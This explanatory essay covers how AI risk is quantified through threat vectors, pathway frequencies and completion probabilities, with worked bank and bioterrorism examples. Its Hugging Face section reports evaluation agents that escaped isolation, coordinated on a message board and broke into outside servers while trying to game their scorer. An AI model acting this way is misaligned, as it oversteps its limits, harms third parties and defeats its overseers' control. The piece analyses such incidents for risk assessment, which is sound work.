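# Breaking the risk from an AI system into threat vectors and estimating the frequency and impact of each

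## What a threat vector is and how risk is calculated from it

Scenario-based risk analysis estimates how much harm a technical system is likely to cause. The analyst lists the separate ways harm could occur, estimates how often each begins, how likely it is to end in harm and how severe that harm would be, and then combines the estimates arithmetically. The method began in the nuclear and aerospace industries and spread to information security, and researchers have recently started applying it to artificial intelligence. Regulators are also interested in it. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models are expected to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody has yet settled what those methods are.

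The definition of risk that most of this work starts from comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Someone who wants to know the risk of a course of action, they argue, wants the answers to three questions: What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One set of answers is a triplet, made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and the damage $x_i$ that it does. The risk is the complete list of triplets:

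$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Each scenario on the list is a category of events. In a reactor, for example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the same event would count twice.

### Source, vector, pathway and harm

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which they define as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but a person runs a great risk crossing it in a rowboat and a small one crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

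The source of risk in an AI system is typically a capability, such as skill at writing persuasive messages or at operating other software. A capability causes damage only through some particular means, called a threat vector, such as phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), leaked data, or a wrongly executed payment. A pathway is one complete causal chain from the source of risk, through a threat vector, to a defined harm, which is a loss in a stated unit such as dollars or deaths. One capability can be the source of many pathways, and one vector can belong to several of them. For example, phishing may lead to an emptied savings account or to a hospital that cannot open its patient files.

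Sources define "vector" slightly differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which deals mainly with cybercrime, describes a scenario by its attacker, its target and its vector, meaning the type of attack. This definition suits crime but leaves out accidents. Microsoft's guide for engineers, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, lists confidently wrong answers, and users who rely on them, alongside hostile vectors such as prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the system follows as an instruction. The broader sense of "vector", the means by which harm comes about, covers both attacks and accidents.

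Much of the published evidence on dangerous AI consists of benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of tasks. These scores measure the source of risk but none of the later steps that lead to harm. If a model solves 80% of a set of hacking problems, we can't infer from that score how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack, how well the victims would defend themselves or how much damage a successful attack would do. The score is also not in a unit of harm. The same model, with the same score, can pose very different risks at two firms if one lets it move money and the other only lets it answer questions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model and never as its output. Scores can still be good evidence for some factors in the calculation, most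 obviously the chance that an attacker with the model's help gets past a certain step.

### The formula

For a single pathway, the expected annual loss is the product of three factors. For the whole system, the analyst adds up the pathways:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = \sum_i f_i \times p_i \times c_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency, the number of times a year that pathway $i$ starts, whether or not it succeeds. The probability that the pathway, once started, runs to completion is $p_i$, and $c_i$ is the impact, the harm from one completed pathway. The units are consistent, since starts per year times completions per start times dollars per completion gives dollars per year. The product of the first two factors is the expected number of completed events in a year.

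Murray and colleagues use this same product, and nuclear regulators do essentially the same. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how analysts estimate the frequency of an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and multiply it by the probabilities of the failure sequences that lead from that event to a given outcome.

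The frequency and the probability are often different kinds of numbers. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" only for the result of repeated trials, which could in principle be counted, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They define probability using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. An analyst who puts the probability of completion at 0.02 is as confident of completion as of drawing a coupon numbered 20 or less. A firm may have logs of attempted attacks but never have seen one succeed, so it can estimate $f$ from data but must rely largely on judgement for $p$.

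In information security, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) uses the same three factors under other names. Jackson and colleagues consider it the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the industry standard for FAIR, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The threat event frequency is how often somebody or something acts against an asset. The vulnerability is the probability that such an act causes a loss, rather than a flaw in software as in everyday security usage. Multiplying the two gives the loss event frequency. The third factor is the loss magnitude. An analyst with suitable data can also split the threat event frequency into how often an attacker comes into contact with the asset and how likely the attacker is to then act against it.

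FAIR measures loss from the standpoint of the party that owns the asset, so harm to anyone else counts only to the extent that it causes the owner a loss. Its designers had in mind human attackers with fairly stable habits and skills. Jackson and colleagues object that it does not account for AI systems that act as attackers themselves, or for capabilities that change quickly, and that it lacks the causal structure needed to trace how a given capability opens a given pathway. Despite these objections, I think the three factors still apply in FAIR and similar schemes, but their values go out of date faster for AI.

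### A bank's customer assistant

This example and all its figures are invented. A bank gives its customers an AI assistant that can read their accounts and start payments. The bank's analysts consider three pathways and count only the cost to the bank. In the first, an outsider tricks the assistant into disclosing customer records. In the second, the assistant gives a customer wrong advice without anyone intending harm, and the bank has to cover the loss. In the third, a criminal gets the assistant to start a large fraudulent payment.

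| Pathway | Starts per year | Probability of completion | Completed events per year | Impact | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed records | 40 attempts | 0.02 | 0.8 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Wrong advice | 100,000 conversations | 0.0002 | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Fraudulent payment | 5 attempts | 0.01 | 0.05 | $4 million | $200,000 |
| Total | | | | | $640,000 |

The pathway with the most completed events contributes least to the total, and the one with the largest single loss comes second, so neither frequency nor impact alone determines the ranking. The table also allows a rough estimate of what a safeguard is worth. Halving the chance of a successful disclosure would save an expected $200,000 a year, as much as eliminating fraudulent payments.

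Microsoft's guide rejects this kind of multiplication for very widely used systems because a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day. The wrong-advice row suggests that this problem comes from leaving out the frequency. A probability of 0.0002 looks negligible, but over 100,000 conversations a year it comes to 20 cases, and the formula counts all of them. Microsoft also worries that people will use a low likelihood as an excuse to ignore a severe harm, and the formula does not prevent that.

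### Event trees and fault trees

Each probability of completion in the table covers several events that must all happen, or several alternative ways one event can happen. Analysts show these in two kinds of diagram.

An event tree runs forward in time. It begins with the first event and branches at each point where a safeguard can succeed or fail, until every branch has reached an end. For the fraudulent payment, the first event is a criminal's attempt. Suppose that the assistant accepts the criminal's instruction with probability 0.2; that, if it does, the bank's payment check misses the fraud with probability 0.25; and that, if the check misses it, the bank fails to recall the money in time with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 attempts, the assistant would then refuse 800, the check would stop 150, the bank would recall 40 payments, and 10 would go through. That is the 0.01 of the table:

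$$0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.01$$

Each probability after the first applies only to the attempts that reached that step. The tree also shows which safeguard stopped each of the 990 failed attempts.

A fault tree runs backward from the harm. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome at the top and works down through its possible causes, joining them with logical gates. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur together; under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Take the disclosed records. An attempt succeeds if the assistant opens the wrong customer's account AND the filter on its answers lets the data through, OR if the assistant accepts a false proof of identity. If the wrong account has a probability of 0.05, the filter then misses the data with probability 0.3, and the false proof works with probability 0.005, the top of the tree comes to

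$$(0.05 \times 0.3) + 0.005 = 0.02$$

Adding the two routes' probabilities at the OR gate is correct only if the routes can never both succeed in the same attempt. If they can, the analyst subtracts the probability that both succeed, which is tiny when each route's probability is small.

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, describes the two diagrams as outgoing and incoming trees, and notes that very different first events can lead to the same end state. Both diagrams are therefore useful in practice. Analysts can use an event tree when they know what may start the trouble and want to see where it leads, and a fault tree when they know which harm to prevent and need to find everything that could cause it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, on American nuclear power plants, was the first large application of the two methods. Murray and colleagues use an approach like a fault tree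 when they break down the probability that a cyberattack succeeds, and in general they keep splitting until an expert could reasonably estimate each part.

### What a single total leaves out

The $640,000 is an average over many imagined years, and hardly any actual year would look like it. If completed events arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a year follows from the expected number:

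$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-f_i p_i}$$

The expected number of record disclosures in a year is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is about 55%. For fraudulent payments, the expected number is 0.05 and the chance of at least one is about 5%. Some wrong advice is practically certain. In about 43 years out of 100, the bank would see neither a disclosure nor a fraudulent payment and would lose about $40,000. The chance of losing at least $500,000 in a year is about 57%, at least $1 million about 23%, and at least $4 million about 5%.

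Kaplan and Garrick call the graph of such a list a risk curve, and they hold that it describes the risk better than its average does. They prefer "probability *and* consequence" to the common phrase "probability times consequence", because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which is essentially Microsoft's second worry. In the bank's case, 100 pieces of wrong advice a year at $2,000 each would have the same expected cost as the fraudulent payment, $200,000. The bank could pay for the advice out of its ordinary budget. The fraudulent payment would cost it nothing in about nineteen years out of twenty, but at least $4 million at once in the other year, which a small bank might not survive.

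The expected loss is still useful. It is the right figure for an insurer that covers a thousand such banks, and it is convenient for comparing safeguards whose worst cases are similar. For a single bank, or for a harm that can happen only once, the separate rows and the curve matter more. The curve in this example is oversimplified, since it uses single values where a real analysis would use ranges.

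The alternative to decomposition is holistic judgement, in which an expert estimates the risk from the whole system directly, say "about $1 million a year", without a stated rule for combining its parts. The expert may well consider attackers, safeguards and costs, but only implicitly. Murray and colleagues, who favour decomposition, concede that an overall estimate can include routes to harm that an explicit list of steps would miss.

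## Dividing the harm into separate pathways

Somebody has to list the pathways before the formula can add them up. A good list covers every important harm without counting any harm twice. Each pathway must also be narrow enough for somebody to estimate its frequency, probability of completion and impact.

The bank's list already allows double counting. Suppose a criminal tricks the assistant into disclosing a customer's records and then uses them to get a fraudulent payment through. If the analysts count the stolen money in both the disclosure row and the payment row, the total is too high. They need a rule for assigning each loss to one row. For example, stolen money could always go in the payment row, with only fines and the cost of notifying customers in the disclosure row.

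The demands also conflict with each other. If the analysts divided all losses into those caused by criminals and those that were not, every loss would fall into exactly one category, but nobody could sensibly estimate either, because the first would mix a leaked address with a $4 million theft. Narrower pathways are easier to picture, but some events will fit none of them, and there are fewer data on each. The bank sees 40 disclosure attempts a year, an average of two of each if the analysts distinguish 20 kinds. Overlapping categories leave fewer gaps but count some losses twice.

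### Crossing attackers, targets and vectors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) list AI-enabled cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using the methodology developed by the organisation SaferAI. They considered describing each attack by its attacker, target, vector, intent and level of defence. They kept only the first three because the intent follows from the attacker and vector, and the level of defence follows from the target.

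The researchers used existing classifications where they could. They sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For targets, they merged American and British government lists of critical sectors into four groups: organisations with money or data worth stealing, such as banks and hospitals; organisations of interest to foreign states; infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems; and transport and emergency services. For vectors, they began with seven categories from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These were too small, since phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack, so the researchers worked with cybersecurity experts to define fuller sequences.

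Five levels of attacker and four groups of targets make 20 pairs, and adding even six vectors would make 120 combinations. Murray and colleagues reduced the number with four filters. They favoured scenarios with a history of real cases, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and removed near-duplicates. This left them with nine scenarios, and they estimate that current AI raises the risk in seven.

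| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Social engineering, fraudulent business email |
| Data breach | OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion |
| Access brokering | OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing, password-stealing software |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic |
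| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Small firms with money or data | Break-in through a public application, double extortion |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Large firms with money or data | Break-in through a public application, double extortion |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Small facility | Sabotage of control systems by way of the office network |
| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Large facility | Sabotage of control systems by way of the office network |
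| Espionage | OC5 | Organisations of interest to foreign states | Malware that changes its form, data theft |

Each filter makes the set of scenarios more manageable but less complete. Preferring historically common attacks favours what criminals did before AI, although the exercise is meant to find out what AI changes. The realism filter has a similar weakness. It rules out, for example, amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, which they generally can't do now but might be able to do with a sufficiently capable model. The paired scenarios for small and large targets test whether AI helps an attacker take on a better-defended victim, but the attacker's level stays the same within each pair. The filter for expected uplift required a rough guess about where AI matters before any modelling was done. No scenario in the final set targets transport or the emergency services.

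After duplicates are removed, each of the nine remaining scenarios represents a family of similar attacks, so its frequency has to cover the whole family for the nine to add up to a total. Some double counting is still possible. For example, an access broker breaks into a network and sells the access to other criminals. If the buyer then steals the victim's data, the same loss could be counted under both "access brokering" and "data breach".

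Counting the same obstacle twice within a single pathway has the opposite effect, making an attack look less likely than it is. Murray and colleagues sometimes leave out the step in which an attacker evades the victim's defences, or give it a probability of 100%, because the estimates for the other steps already allow for evasion.

### Starting from the system or from the loss

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system rather than from an attacker, so it can include accidents. It sorts the system's "aspects" into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is its information about particular fields, such as biology or software flaws. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it acts, such as internet access. Impact domains are the parts of people's lives, society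 or the natural world that could be harmed.

In bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and asks which new harms become possible. The assessor also looks for harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people wanted, as with the bank's wrong advice. Harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people didn't want, counts too. An example would be an assistant that skilfully talked customers into loans they couldn't afford. Two aspects can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. Since ten aspects have 45 pairs and 120 triples, assessors examine the pairs and rely on catalogues of known and imagined threats for larger combinations.

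Assessors turn a hazard into a pathway by tracing it forward from the system, with tools such as event trees, and backward from the harm, with tools such as fault trees. For example, an assistant that can take in outside documents stores a misleading one that somebody planted. Later, while answering an ordinary question, it recalls the document and forwards private data to a stranger. An assessor could find this pathway by starting from the assistant's ability to take in documents or from the leaked data. If the assessor finds it in only one of these searches, the other was probably incomplete.

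Wisakanto and colleagues consider a full list of AI harms impossible and choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also let categories overlap on purpose, because real risks are interconnected and strict boundaries would make the interactions harder to analyse. Overlap works reasonably well for their output, broad bands of likelihood and severity, but it can cause double counting when an analyst adds up harms in dollars. If the same leak appears under both internet access and privacy, the analyst has to remove one entry before adding.

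An organisation that wants to know its own financial exposure can instead classify threats by the losses they cause. Huwyler's (2025) preprint *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* sets out the AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy, which groups 53 sub-threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning of training data or models, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (declining accuracy as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler links each domain to types of business loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation). Privacy threats, for example, lead mainly to losses of confidentiality and to legal losses such as fines, so the analyst knows which costs to estimate. The taxonomy includes accidents and slow decline, which need no attacker. As in FAIR, though, harm to outsiders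 counts only when it causes the organisation a loss.

Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and classified all of them. He puts 81 under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs and 7 under supply chain, but doesn't itemise the other nine. The preprint's methods and results sections also describe the cases differently. According to the methods section, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025 and mostly involve unreliable outputs and biases. According to the results, they come from reports between 30 May and 17 November 2025, misuse is by far the most common domain, and biases are rare. Huwyler doesn't mention anyone else independently classifying the cases.

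Even without these inconsistencies, the test's 100% figure would be weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, though the taxonomy may well be a useful checklist. The misuse domain covers AI used for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", which is broad enough to fit almost any incident. Huwyler had also used the same database to help rank the sub-threats, so the test was not fully independent. Even if every incident has a place in the taxonomy, some could be counted twice. Tainted open-source models fall under poisoning while compromised pre-trained models fall under the supply chain, and model extraction appears under both adversarial inputs and intellectual property.

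### Why the sum comes out too low

No pathway has a negative expected loss, so a sum over some pathways can't exceed the sum over all of them:

$$\sum_{\text{listed}} f_i p_i c_i \le \sum_{\text{listed}} f_i p_i c_i + \sum_{\text{unlisted}} f_j p_j c_j$$

For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. They add that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has good classifications. The sum of the estimates can be relied on as a lower bound only if the pathways don't overlap and the individual estimates aren't too high. An analyst who overestimates every listed pathway by a factor of three may overshoot the true total despite the missing pathways.

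How much the missing pathways matter depends on the decision. Suppose the bank's board will accept an expected annual loss of at most $1 million. The three pathways in the table add up to $640,000. If the unlisted ones add another $500,000, the expected loss is $1.14 million, which is over the limit, but a reader of the table wouldn't know. To show that the assistant is safe enough, the analysts need an upper bound on the total, which requires some estimate of what they left out.

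Ranking defences is easier, because the cost of unlisted pathways drops out of the comparison if neither defence affects them. Halving the chance of a successful disclosure saves the bank twice as much as halving the chance of a successful fraudulent payment. The ranking can still be wrong for a general defence, such as letting the assistant read accounts but never move money. This would also block some pathways that nobody had thought of, so an analyst who relied on the table would undervalue it.

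### An "everything else" category

Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a final category for all scenarios the analyst hasn't thought of. This makes the list complete by definition, but someone still has to assign a number to that category. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" for unforeseen risks, which leaves open how large it should be.

A clean operating record can help to limit the number. If unlisted events happen independently at a constant rate of $f$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-fT}$. This falls to 5% when $fT$ is about 3, so after $T$ years without an event, $3/T$ is an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. If 60 banks had each run a similar assistant for two years with no serious loss outside the three pathways, those 120 assistant-years would limit the rate to 0.025 events a year. At $4 million per event, the last row would be at most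 $100,000 a year. With only the bank's own two years, the same calculation gives limits of 1.5 events and $6 million a year, which are too loose to be useful.

The calculation assumes that the banks would have noticed and reported such losses, and that the assistants stay roughly the same. If the bank installs a new model with new abilities, the old record is much weaker evidence. The $4 million is also a guess, since nobody knows what an unknown kind of event would cost.

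Where there are recorded incidents, the analyst can use the Good–Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If 50 incidents include four such kinds, the chance is about 8%. The result depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents, and with categories as broad as Huwyler's misuse domain, hardly any incident would count as new. The estimate also measures the share of incidents rather than of losses, and the missing kinds may cause larger losses.

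If neither kind of record exists, the analysts can work backward from the decision. The bank has $360,000 a year left under the board's limit. An unlisted event that cost $3.6 million and happened once every ten years would use up that amount. The board may find it easier to discuss whether such an event is plausible than to choose a figure for the row directly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill, ExploitGym, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet, but they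 got around both restrictions. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained what OpenAI describes as limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI also names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The agents believed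 that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The basic facts are fairly well established, but the size of the harm is less certain. OpenAI defined the period that the outside investigators could examine. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, explains in a summary with the same title that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the extent of the security compromise. The account of what the agents accessed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, and it doesn't estimate the loss in dollars.

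None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers this incident. Murray and colleagues write that "there needs to be a threat actor", and all nine scenarios begin with a human one. Their report is about misuse, and this incident wasn't misuse, so the sum of the nine scenarios is not the whole cyber risk from AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, had already objected that the phrase "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, although some AI risks have no clear one. Chin classifies risks partly by whether anybody intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting. At Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents together caused harm that no human intended, and an analyst who begins by choosing a human attacker will miss that combination.

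Adding "AI agent" to the list of attackers would only partly solve the problem. The levels of operational capacity could still describe the agents' skill, but their frequency would have to be estimated differently. SaferAI multiplies the number of criminal attackers by the attempts each makes per year. A better starting point for agents under evaluation might be the number of test runs in which an agent that can hack is imperfectly isolated. The filter for historical prevalence would also probably have removed such a scenario in 2025.

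Huwyler's taxonomy does little better, since none of its 53 sub-threats describes an AI system that attacks another company on its own initiative. An assessor could still classify the event as misuse, which would preserve the taxonomy's 100% coverage. The approach of Wisakanto and colleagues fits the event more naturally, because its hazards include harmful coordination between AI systems and the circumvention of safety measures. An assessor could have traced a pathway from hacking skill and a shared server to an outside company. But it's hard to know whether anybody using the framework in 2025 would have written that pathway down, let alone given it a serious probability.

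The early steps did leave evidence. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One of its teams noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. With those records, an analyst could have defined a pathway that starts whenever an agent gets out of its isolated environment, and begun counting these escapes more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

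## Estimating how often a pathway is started

The frequency in each row of the bank's table depends on what the analyst counts as a start. For wrong advice, the bank counted 100,000 conversations a year in which a customer asks for advice, each with a 0.0002 chance of ending in a loss. It could instead have counted only the conversations in which the assistant gets the advice wrong. If that happens in 1% of them, the pathway starts 1,000 times a year, and each start has a 0.02 chance of causing a loss. Both definitions give 20 losses a year. The estimate is wrong if the analyst combines the frequency from one with the probability from the other. For example, 1,000 starts at 0.0002 would give only one loss every five years.

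### Attacks and accidents

For deliberate harm, the frequency is the number of people who are both capable and willing, multiplied by the attempts each of them makes in a year:

$$f_{\text{attack}} = N_{\text{capable and willing}} \times a$$

If eight fraudsters each try five times a year to extract customer records, the bank faces 40 attempts a year. The frequency includes failed attempts, so "capable" should mean able to make a real attempt. An analyst who leaves out everyone too unskilled to succeed, and then also lowers the probability of completion for lack of skill, counts that lack of skill twice.

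The analyst also has to make an assumption about how capability and willingness are correlated. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in 100 is capable of an attack and one in 10,000 is willing. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of one person who is both, but this assumes that capable people are as likely to be willing as anyone else. If willingness is ten times as common among capable people as in the whole population, the estimate rises to ten people.

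For accidents, the frequency is the number of uses multiplied by the rate at which the triggering condition occurs:

$$f_{\text{accident}} = U \times r$$

The bank's assistant might hold 2 million conversations a year, and customers might ask for advice in 5% of them, which gives the 100,000. The bank can read both numbers from its logs once the assistant is in use. Before launch it has only test results, so it must assume that its testers ask the sort of questions real customers will. It must also assume that the rate won't change as customers come to trust the assistant and bring it harder problems. Assuming that accidents happen independently affects the estimated spread of the losses more than their average. Accidents can be linked, because one faulty update could give thousands of customers the same wrong answer in a day, after years without trouble.

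### Choosing a reference class

The obvious way to estimate a frequency is to count past events, but the analyst must choose which events to count and which population to divide by, a choice called the reference class. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how often a lone attacker, defined as one person or a group of up to five, tries to start an epidemic. No terrorist has ever deliberately caused one, so Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, collected several reference classes, some close to the subject and some with better data. The table gives his figures in a common unit, events per million people per year.

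| Reference class | Cases and population | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 among 333,000 pilots | 0.3 |
| Mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 845 among 250 million adults | 0.08 |
| Pursuit of biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | About 6.5 among 21 million science and engineering graduates | 0.01 |
| Plots to kill an American president since 1945 | 32 among 175 million adults | 0.002 |
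| Past pursuers of weapons of mass destruction who might have chosen an epidemic, 1970–2024 | About 2.5 among 21 million graduates | 0.002 |
| Extreme beliefs multiplied by the share of believers who act | Calculated, not counted | 0.0005 |

The highest rate is about 600 times the lowest. Righetti treats the rates for pilots and mass shootings as upper limits and thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than either. The fifth row, which looks closest to the subject, rests on one strong case and six doubtful ones. The strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Righetti's own definition of a lone attacker excludes Aum because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

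### Unreported attempts and doubtful attribution

The public record also leaves out some events. Police may foil a plot without publicising it, and people who give up rarely announce it. Righetti compares the public record for ricin, a poison, with what specialists told him. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record misses at least 29 cases out of 30.

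Harm involving AI is recorded as such only if somebody also recognises that AI played a part. A victim of phishing can't usually tell whether a person or a model wrote the message. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind it. A report can also overstate AI's role, for example by blaming it for a fraud in which the criminal used it only to correct the spelling.

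Incident databases therefore count reports, and the number of reports depends on much more than the number of events:

$$\text{reported AI incidents} = \text{events} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share published} \times \text{share attributed to AI}$$

Suppose 1,000 events occur in a year, victims notice half of them, a fifth of those become public, and reporters connect 30% of the public ones with AI. An incident database then gains 30 entries. If reporters become more interested the next year and make the connection in 60% of cases, the entries double even though the number of events is the same. A database also overstates the number of events if it files several news stories about one event separately. The AI Incident Database, which Huwyler used to test his taxonomy, helps show what kinds of harm occur. To estimate frequency from it, an analyst would need separate estimates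 of the three shares, for example from a survey that asks a random sample of firms about all their losses.

### What an empty record proves

For the most serious pathways there may be no events to count. The 95% upper limit used earlier for the "everything else" category applies here as well. For an event with the same probability $p$ every year, the exact bound after $n$ empty years is:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

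Fifty years without an event give an upper bound of about 6% a year (5.8% without the approximation). If the annual probability were any higher, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of seeing no events in that time. This doesn't imply that 6% is likely. The true probability may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

Righetti's central estimates put the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% today, possibly rising to about 1% with much more capable AI. At 0.15%, 50 years would pass without such an epidemic about 93% of the time, and at 1% about 60% of the time. Fifty years without one is therefore unsurprising under either estimate and is only weak evidence for one over the other. Lowering the bound to 0.15% would take 2,000 years without such an epidemic.

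The absence of epidemics also puts an upper limit only on our estimate of successful attempts, not of all attempts. Perhaps nobody has tried, or several people have tried and failed. This matters for AI because a model that supplies the missing skill could raise the risk quickly if many people are already trying and lack only that skill, but would change much less if hardly anyone wants to try.

Any claim about $n$ comparable years depends heavily on which years count as comparable. If 45 of the 50 years came before a technology that makes the attack easier, only five are comparable, and the bound rises from 6% to 45% a year. When a developer releases a model with a new ability, there are no comparable years yet, and so there is no bound. An analyst can still multiply the old bound by a guess at how much the risk has grown. Multiplying 6% by seven gives 42%, for example, but the seven is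 a judgement that the record can't confirm.

### Righetti's model of AI and bioterrorism

Since the record is such limited evidence, Righetti calculates the frequency from its parts. He divides the world's potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else of working age, counting only those with enough money for an attempt. The sizes of these groups are the best-supported inputs. For the STEM group, he starts with the roughly 435,000 STEM graduates American universities produce each year. He multiplies this by 25 to include graduates from earlier years who still count, by 0.6 to include only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the rest of the world. The result is about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

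For each group he then estimates the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as police detection, and the share who would try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of serious effort. He also estimates the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths, and the number of deaths if it does.

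The AI scenario starts from the results of two hypothetical experiments. In the first, researchers give one group of STEM graduates the best available AI models and another group only the internet and AI from 2023. After three months, the share who can make a virus as complex as influenza is ten percentage points higher in the first group. In the second, judges from the national security field rate the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. Righetti considers what would follow if nobody added safeguards.

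Righetti works out how many people could succeed and then how many of them would try, so his calculation doesn't show the number of attempts. First multiplying the size of each group by its rate of trying gives that number. In the table, an arrow shows a change from today's value to the value in the AI scenario. The number of attempts and the last row are calculated from his rounded inputs.

| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
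|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.045 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

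The last row adds up to 0.16% today and 1.14% in the AI scenario, close to Righetti's simulated results of 0.15% and 1.05%. (His summary table labels the practical-obstacles row as the share of people caught or stopped, but the totals are right only if it is the share who get through.) On these estimates, the world now has about 2.6 attempts a year, of which one in 1,600 causes an epidemic. In the AI scenario it would have 5.2 attempts a year, of which one in 460 does. The risk rises sevenfold because attempts become twice as frequent and each is about 3.5 times as likely to be completed.

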